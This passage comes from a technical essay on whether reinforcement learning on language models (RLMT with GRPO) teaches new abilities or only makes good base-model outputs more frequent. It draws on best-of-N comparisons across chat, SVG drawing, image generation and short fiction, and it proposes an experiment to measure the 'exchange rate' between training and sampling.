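This average can favour a trace that usually leads to worse answers. Suppose a careless trace leads to answers worth 13, 3 or 2 points, and a careful one to answers worth 9, 8 or 10, all equally likely. With β at 10, the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, so the careful trace gains more. With β at 1, they are about 147,000 and 11,000, and the careless trace gains 13 times as much. After the careless trace, the optimal policy would then give the 13-point answer almost every time, so the two bad answers hardly matter.

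### Why this is a weak limit

Reweighting alone can produce enormous changes when β is small. Suppose one plan appears once in 10,000 samples and scores one point higher than the others, which all have the same score.

| β | Factor for a one-point lead | Plan's share under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 69% |
| 0.001 | About 10^434 | Practically 100% |

The last row uses RLMT's KL coefficient, assuming the penalty applies to the raw scores. At that setting, the formula rules out almost nothing, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. RLMT's short training run stops far from the formula's optimum, so the formula doesn't predict what the trained model will do.

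The formula also treats every prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. If training rewards adding up the costs of a meal plan, the model may start adding up costs in a travel budget, even if it had not done so in any sampled travel budget.

### What one run can sample

An RLMT run with GRPO samples 61,440 outputs, eight for each prompt. The table shows how often a feature would appear in these outputs if it occurred at a constant rate.

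| Rate per output | Chance of appearing for a given prompt | Expected number in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 614 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 61 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 0.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.06 |

If only one in a thousand outputs for a request contains an especially good plan, the run has less than a 1% chance of sampling that plan and reinforcing it. But if the same way of planning works for many requests, the run will sample it about 61 times. The planted bonus for "absolutely" shows how quickly such a feature can spread. That run used each prompt only once, so the model was applying the habit to prompts it had not seen before.

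General habits can also combine into answers that the starting model would almost never write. Suppose a model lists the conditions of a request in 10% of its outputs, and adds up the costs, checks for allergens and revises the plan equally often. If these habits are independent, all four appear together in one output in 10,000. If training raises each to 80%, they appear together in 41% of outputs. The starting model would need about 5,300 samples per prompt to match that, even with a perfect picker. Each habit was fairly common from the start, so a high exchange rate doesn't prove that the model has learned a new skill.

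### Drawing with code

Continuous scores don't by themselves prevent the loss at large k that Yue and colleagues found. Bagirov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter programming model with GRPO, rewarding each program by the share of tests it passed. The model solved more CodeContests problems in one try (25.7% instead of 21.1%) but fewer within 128 tries (51.6% instead of 54.1%). However, each of these problems still has a correct solution.

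Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to draw by writing SVG, a text format that describes shapes on a canvas. The model reads a caption and writes code, which software turns into a picture. The reward is the picture's similarity to the caption, as measured by SigLIP, a model that compares images with text. Code that doesn't produce a picture receives no reward.

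They then plotted best-of-N scores for checkpoints between steps 30 and 900. The later checkpoints scored higher, but their lead over step 30 shrank as N grew. Based on straight lines fitted to these leads, the step-30 model would catch up at somewhere between a million and a hundred million samples. In mathematics, the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of samples.

These figures are extrapolations, so they support "a great many" better than any particular number. They also measure only what training added after step 30, not the whole difference from the untrained model. SigLIP was used to provide the reward, pick the best drawing and score the result, so part of the lead could come from exploiting its flaws. However, the improvement is not just a SigLIP artefact. When a separate model rated how well single drawings combined the requested objects, colours and positions, the average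 rose from 8.8 out of 100 for the untrained model to 60.8 for the trained one.

The changes in the drawings fit the calculation about combined habits. The trained model kept using the same basic shapes but divided objects into more parts. Its motorcycle had four parts at step 30 and eight, placed more accurately, at step 900. A drawing that needs eight good parts at once can be extremely rare even if the model can draw each part.

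Like chat, the task has no single right answer, and the model is the same one that Bhaskar and colleagues used in a zero run. But similarity to a caption is a much narrower goal than people's preferences. The result is also weak evidence about reasoning traces, because Chen and colleagues found almost no difference between models that reasoned before drawing and models that didn't. They suggest that the code itself serves as the plan.

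### Images checked by people

Bhatnagar measured an exchange rate with human judges. The starting model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates images from text. The other version was trained with reinforcement learning to generate images that pass an automatic object detector's checks. The 398 new prompts asked for particular objects, colours, numbers or positions, so people could decide whether an image was correct, even though many different images could be correct for the same prompt.

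In one test, a person looked through the starting model's images for a correct one. The result depended on whether the prompt specified a position, such as one object to the left of another.

| | No position (319 prompts) | Position (79 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| One image from the trained model is correct | 75.9% | 92.4% |
| The starting model draws a correct image | 76.2% within 3 images | 51.9% within 8 images |

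When a prompt doesn't specify a position, one image from the trained model is worth about three from the starting model, but when it does, even eight are far from enough to match it. The same person saw the starting model's images for a prompt one after another, which may have helped that model, but the difference between the two kinds of prompt also appeared in the other human tests.

The starting model did worse overall than the trained model when a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, chose the best of its 16 images. People judged the chosen image correct 5.5 percentage points less often than a single image from the trained model in one test and 6.5 points less often in another.

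The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the starting model failed in 128 tries, while the reverse happened for only three. With 1,024 tries, the starting model solved ten of the 20. Most of the remaining ten combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

These results also test the reweighting formula. If the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for an incorrect one, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct image by exp(1/β) for every prompt. The odds rose about sixfold on average, but the increase varied widely between prompts, and sampling noise could not explain 69% of that variation. Training therefore did more than reweight the starting model's correct images by one fixed factor. Shared parameters could explain this, because learning to place one pair of objects may help with other pairs.

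The choice of judge changed the result of the first best-of-16 test considerably.

| Judge | Best-of-16 minus one trained image (points) |
|---|---|
| People | −5.5 |
| Object detector, similar to the training reward | −10.8 |
| Vision-language model, similar to the picker | +0.5 |

The detector recognised 90% of the trained model's correct images but 79% of the correct best-of-16 images. The vision-language judge accepted 35% of the incorrect best-of-16 images and 19% of the trained model's incorrect images, probably because the picker had already selected images with errors that vision-language models overlook. A judge comparing written answers could similarly favour the trained policy if it resembles the reward model used in training, or favour the best-of-n answers if it resembles the reward model that picked them.

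The numbers don't carry over to essays, since an image generator neither writes nor reasons in text, but the difference between simple and complex prompts might. The best of a few samples may be enough for a simple request for advice, while a plan with six interacting conditions may be more like the prompt for a green laptop and a pink pizza.

### Short stories

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. A frozen copy of the model compared stories in pairs, on one criterion at a time. Training added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half of the total weight. People preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

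In another experiment, the starting model wrote N stories, compared them in pairs and picked the one with the most wins. From N = 2 onwards, GPT-5.2 preferred these picks to single stories, and the preference grew with N. The starting model can therefore write better stories than it usually does, and can recognise some of them.

A calculation puts the two results on a common scale. If all readers ranked stories in the same way, the best of N stories would beat another story from the same model with probability N/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 stories is equally likely to be the best. That gives 67% for N = 2 and 75% for N = 3, so a win rate of 70.5% would be equivalent to always picking the best of between two and three stories.

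However, readers don't all agree, which pulls win rates towards 50%. If readers reversed the true order in a quarter of comparisons, the same 70.5% would correspond to about ten samples. Either figure is far smaller than the millions for drawings, but Qwen3-4B had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, whereas drawing was nearly new to Qwen2.5-7B.

### What the RLMT runs suggest

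In the zero runs, one pass through about 7,500 prompts turned base models that lost nearly every comparison into usable chat models. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that base models already have some ability to reason about open-ended requests.

A test of factual recall fits this view. With the planning prefix, Llama-3.1-8B answered 20.7% of the PopQA questions correctly before training and 31.2% afterwards. Since such training rarely teaches new facts, the model probably knew these answers already and became better at stating them. It may also have already had the ability to plan well, but better recall doesn't prove that.

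The AlpacaEval scores give a rough minimum for the exchange rate. Llama's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 1.6% to 34.0% in its zero run. If each of the untrained model's answers had the same 1.6% chance of winning, a perfect picker would need 26 of them to reach 34%. For Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 4.4% to 54.0%, it would need 18. The true numbers are higher because some requests are harder than others and no picker is perfect, but the scores don't show how much higher.

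Selecting text by the base model's own probabilities is not enough to close this gap. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) repeatedly resamples parts of an output to favour text to which the base model assigns higher probability, with no training and no reward model. According to scores reprinted in *Sampling via Decision-Flow* (2026), this raised Qwen2.5-7B's AlpacaEval score from 7.05 to 8.59, while a version trained with GRPO on mathematics scored 7.62. The RLMT runs used different test settings, but their gain of about 50 points is far larger than this gain of 1.5.

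Bhaskar and colleagues also point out that the Llama models started behind the Qwen models in chat but finished ahead after RLMT. They suggest that RLMT unlocked abilities that Llama's earlier training had left unused. However, Llama overtook Qwen only in the runs that began with Gemini's examples. In the zero runs, Qwen stayed well ahead, so the warm start may have contributed as much as any latent ability. Bhaskar and colleagues list as a limitation that their study leaves open whether RLMT brings out existing traits or teaches new ones.

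### The missing test

A direct test would measure the exchange rate for RLMT itself. It should begin with the zero runs, where no teacher has changed the starting model.

1. Researchers collect 400 new requests and sort them by type before they see any results. Plans with many conditions should be a separate group.
2. The untrained base model writes 1,024 outputs for each request, with the same planning prefix and length limit as in training. The RLMT model writes one.
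3. Software removes the traces, and the reward model from the RLMT run picks the best of the first 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 answers.
4. People compare each pick with the trained model's answer without knowing which is which.
5. Where the pick from 1,024 answers loses, people also read the next seven answers in the reward model's ranking.

The exchange rate is the smallest N at which people prefer the picked answer at least as often as the trained model's answer. Picking with the reward model used in training gives both methods the same information about what people prefer. With 400 comparisons at each N, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±5 percentage points, compared with ±14 in the human evaluation of 50 prompts.

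Sampling would produce about 410,000 outputs per base model, six to seven times as many as an RLMT run. Reading would take more work than sampling, with 2,400 comparisons, not counting the extra answers in step 5.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The picks catch up by N = 16 | Training mostly makes good answers more frequent |
| The picks never catch up, but people find equally good answers further down the ranking | The reward model is a poor picker |
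| The picks never catch up, and people find nothing as good | The trained model's answers are out of practical reach for the starting model |

The test should be fair to the base model. Bhaskar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes outputs more alike, so part of the test should use a higher temperature. Another part should put a few worked examples in the prompt, as Pang and colleagues did for BOLT, in case the base model fails only because it doesn't follow the format.

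Repeating the test from the warm-started model would show what reinforcement learning adds after training on the teacher's examples. Repeating it with the models that answer directly would show whether the reasoning trace changes the exchange rate.

If the base model never catches up, the researchers would still have to distinguish new skills from new combinations of old habits. They could count how often each habit, such as revising a plan after finding a conflict, appears by itself in the base model's outputs. If a habit is common after training but appears in none of the 410,000 outputs, the base model's rate was probably below about one in 137,000. RLMT would have been unlikely to sample the habit even once from the base model, so it would be a good candidate for something learned during training.
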